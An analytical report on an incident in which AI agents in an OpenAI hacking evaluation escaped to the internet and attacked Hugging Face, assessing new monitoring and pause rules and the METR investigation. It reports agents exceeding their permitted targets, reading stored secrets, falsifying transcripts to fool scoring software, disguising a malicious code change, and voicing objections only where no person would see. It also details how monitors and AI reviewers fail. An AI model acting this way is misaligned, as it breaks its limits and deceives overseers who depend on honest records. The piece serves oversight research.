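The on-call staff's reasoning on 27 June is missing from the public record, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, criticises OpenAI's report for omitting it. The staff might not have known that agents had reached the internet, might have known and thought it acceptable, or might have doubted that they had the authority to stop a large evaluation. Each explanation calls for a different remedy. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents.

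### The new rules for stopping agents

OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in an evaluation or in reinforcement learning. For its more powerful Astra models, the requirement covers all tool use.

When a monitor detects something worrying, OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes. The most severe alerts, such as those about a breach of a critical security boundary, page someone at any hour. The people paged can end the experiment, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also working on software that would end an evaluation if nobody answers the page, and eventually wants severe alerts to trigger a fully automatic shutdown.

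In June, the evaluation continued because the on-call staff saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, a severe alert stops the activity unless someone can show the alert is false.

The rule would probably have made a large difference on 19 July. If the 12:03 alert had counted as severe and the same deadlines had applied, responders would have had to pause the evaluation by 13:03, an hour and forty minutes before the agents read the stored secrets.

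It is less clear what the rule would have changed on 27 June. The alert was correct, but a known evaluation had caused it. Many security analysts would call that a false positive, and a responder who did the same could clear the alert within 30 minutes and let the agents continue. OpenAI has not published its definition of a false positive. To prevent a repeat, an alert should count as false only if the agent stayed within its permitted limits.

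Thirty minutes is also very little time to examine a run. Many transcripts from the incident were several million tokens long. At a normal reading speed, a responder gets through about 10,000 tokens in half an hour, less than 1% of such a transcript. The responder will therefore depend on the monitor's summary and selected passages, and must judge whether the monitor is right mostly from evidence the monitor chose. This favours a pause, since a few passages can show that an agent broke out but cannot easily prove that it didn't.

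Pressure to keep going could weaken the rule, because pausing a large run over a false alarm causes an expensive and very visible delay, while wrongly clearing an alert usually causes no harm that anyone notices. A second review of some cleared alerts would help, as it would with the flags that Anthropic's reviewers dismissed.

Automatic termination would be most useful when nobody is awake to respond to an alert. It suits evaluations well because stopping one usually loses only computing time and some results, and staff can run it again later. The main risk is that frequent false alarms would lead people to raise the alert threshold or exempt certain evaluations, and hacking evaluations would be among the most likely to be exempted.

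### Would the present monitor have caught it?

OpenAI says that its current monitoring system would have caught the early activity and paged its security team "more than a day" before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because, according to METR, the agents were often explicit about what they were doing, and a search of their written reasoning found no attempts to disguise it. A monitor that reads this reasoning should recognise at least some of the misbehaviour.

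But OpenAI made the claim after it had studied the incident. For its review of past runs, it used what it had learned to improve the monitor's recall for these kinds of behaviour. Testing the improved monitor on the same incident shows that it can recognise this attack, but not how well it would recognise a different one.

OpenAI also gives no false-positive rate for the monitor. Suppose an evaluation has 30,000 agents, 1,200 of which misbehave, and the monitor has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. It flags 1,080 of the misbehaving agents and 288 of the others, so its precision is 79%. Precision is high because so many agents are misbehaving. In an evaluation of the same size where every agent behaves well, the monitor would still raise 300 alerts, all false.

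If each alert could page someone, staff would soon stop taking the pages seriously. To average one false alert per evaluation, the monitor would need a false-positive rate of about 0.003%. Grouping related alerts would allow a higher rate, but OpenAI has not said whether its system groups them.

"More than a day" is also vague. The agents regained internet access just over three days before they first extracted data from Hugging Face. A page sent 25 hours before the breach would fit OpenAI's claim, but it would have come more than two days after the agents regained access.

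Even an early page would have worked only if someone had acted on it. OpenAI's responders had received a correct alert two weeks before the attack and decided to let the agents continue. The claim therefore depends at least as much on the new pause rule as on the monitor.

In OpenAI's preliminary experiments with older safeguards, Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. This is somewhat stronger evidence, because OpenAI had released the tool before the attack. But these tests have a similar gap, since OpenAI does not report how often Auto-review would have flagged agents that were hacking only their assigned targets. OpenAI's filters for public models could not have distinguished those agents from ones that went beyond their targets, because the filters are designed to block all hacking tasks of this kind.

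A more convincing test would mix ordinary hacking evaluations with kinds of misbehaviour that the monitor's developers had not seen. OpenAI could publish the number of false pages and how long the agents took to stop after each real page. METR did not check the existing claim. It did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and verifying it was outside the agreed scope.

### Too many transcripts for the investigators

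METR and Redwood also had more material than they could read. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. If each transcript had been only a million tokens long, one person reading full-time would have needed more than 30 years to read the transcripts alone.

The researchers had AI agents do most of the reading, using about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI. These agents searched every transcript for twelve kinds of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face or deceiving people, and rated what they found. They then selected a small number of passages for the researchers to read. The agents' reports came to well over a thousand pages, so the researchers could not check all of those either.

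METR calls these AI readers "often-unreliable". One of them missed a large amount of data when making a chart, and the researchers took some time to notice. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The readers also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. For example, one described how an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding label, but did not make clear that this was deceptive.

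The readers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. METR found no sign that the readers lied, but was not confident that it would have noticed if they had. As with OpenAI's coding monitor, the readers could also have missed problems because they shared the attacking model's blind spots.

Without a sampling check, the researchers might have mistaken an incomplete set of transcripts for the full record. OpenAI had at first provided about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. The researchers picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it, but they could not do so for most of the messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. It then supplied a much fuller set, in which the researchers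 could trace nearly all of a new sample of 100 messages.

Some of the records were also false. Agents trying to deceive the scoring software had worked out how to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. METR found clear cases in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. All the cases it noticed were small, obvious tests, but more skilful changes would have been harder to detect. The first search for deception missed the practice, and a later search specifically for it still missed some known cases. An operator who relies on transcripts should therefore keep a second record of the agent's actions, using software the agent cannot access.

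Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, call the limits of the investigation "terrifying". That is a strong word for an investigation that openly describes its weaknesses and corrected several of them. The message board and Hugging Face's records also support its central finding that hundreds of agents coordinated an attack. The limits matter more for its negative findings, such as the impression that agents rarely tried to hide from people, because an unreliable reader can easily miss a few serious cases among 1,300 transcripts.

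The investigators also looked for agents that had tried to warn a person. They found three to six that had considered it, but none that had done so. One reasoned that reporting exposed credentials was not its task. Others refused to take part in the attack, and some objected on the message board, where only other agents would see it. OpenAI wants to train its models to stop safely when a task is broken, but an agent that notices others misbehaving also needs a way to send a warning that a person will read.
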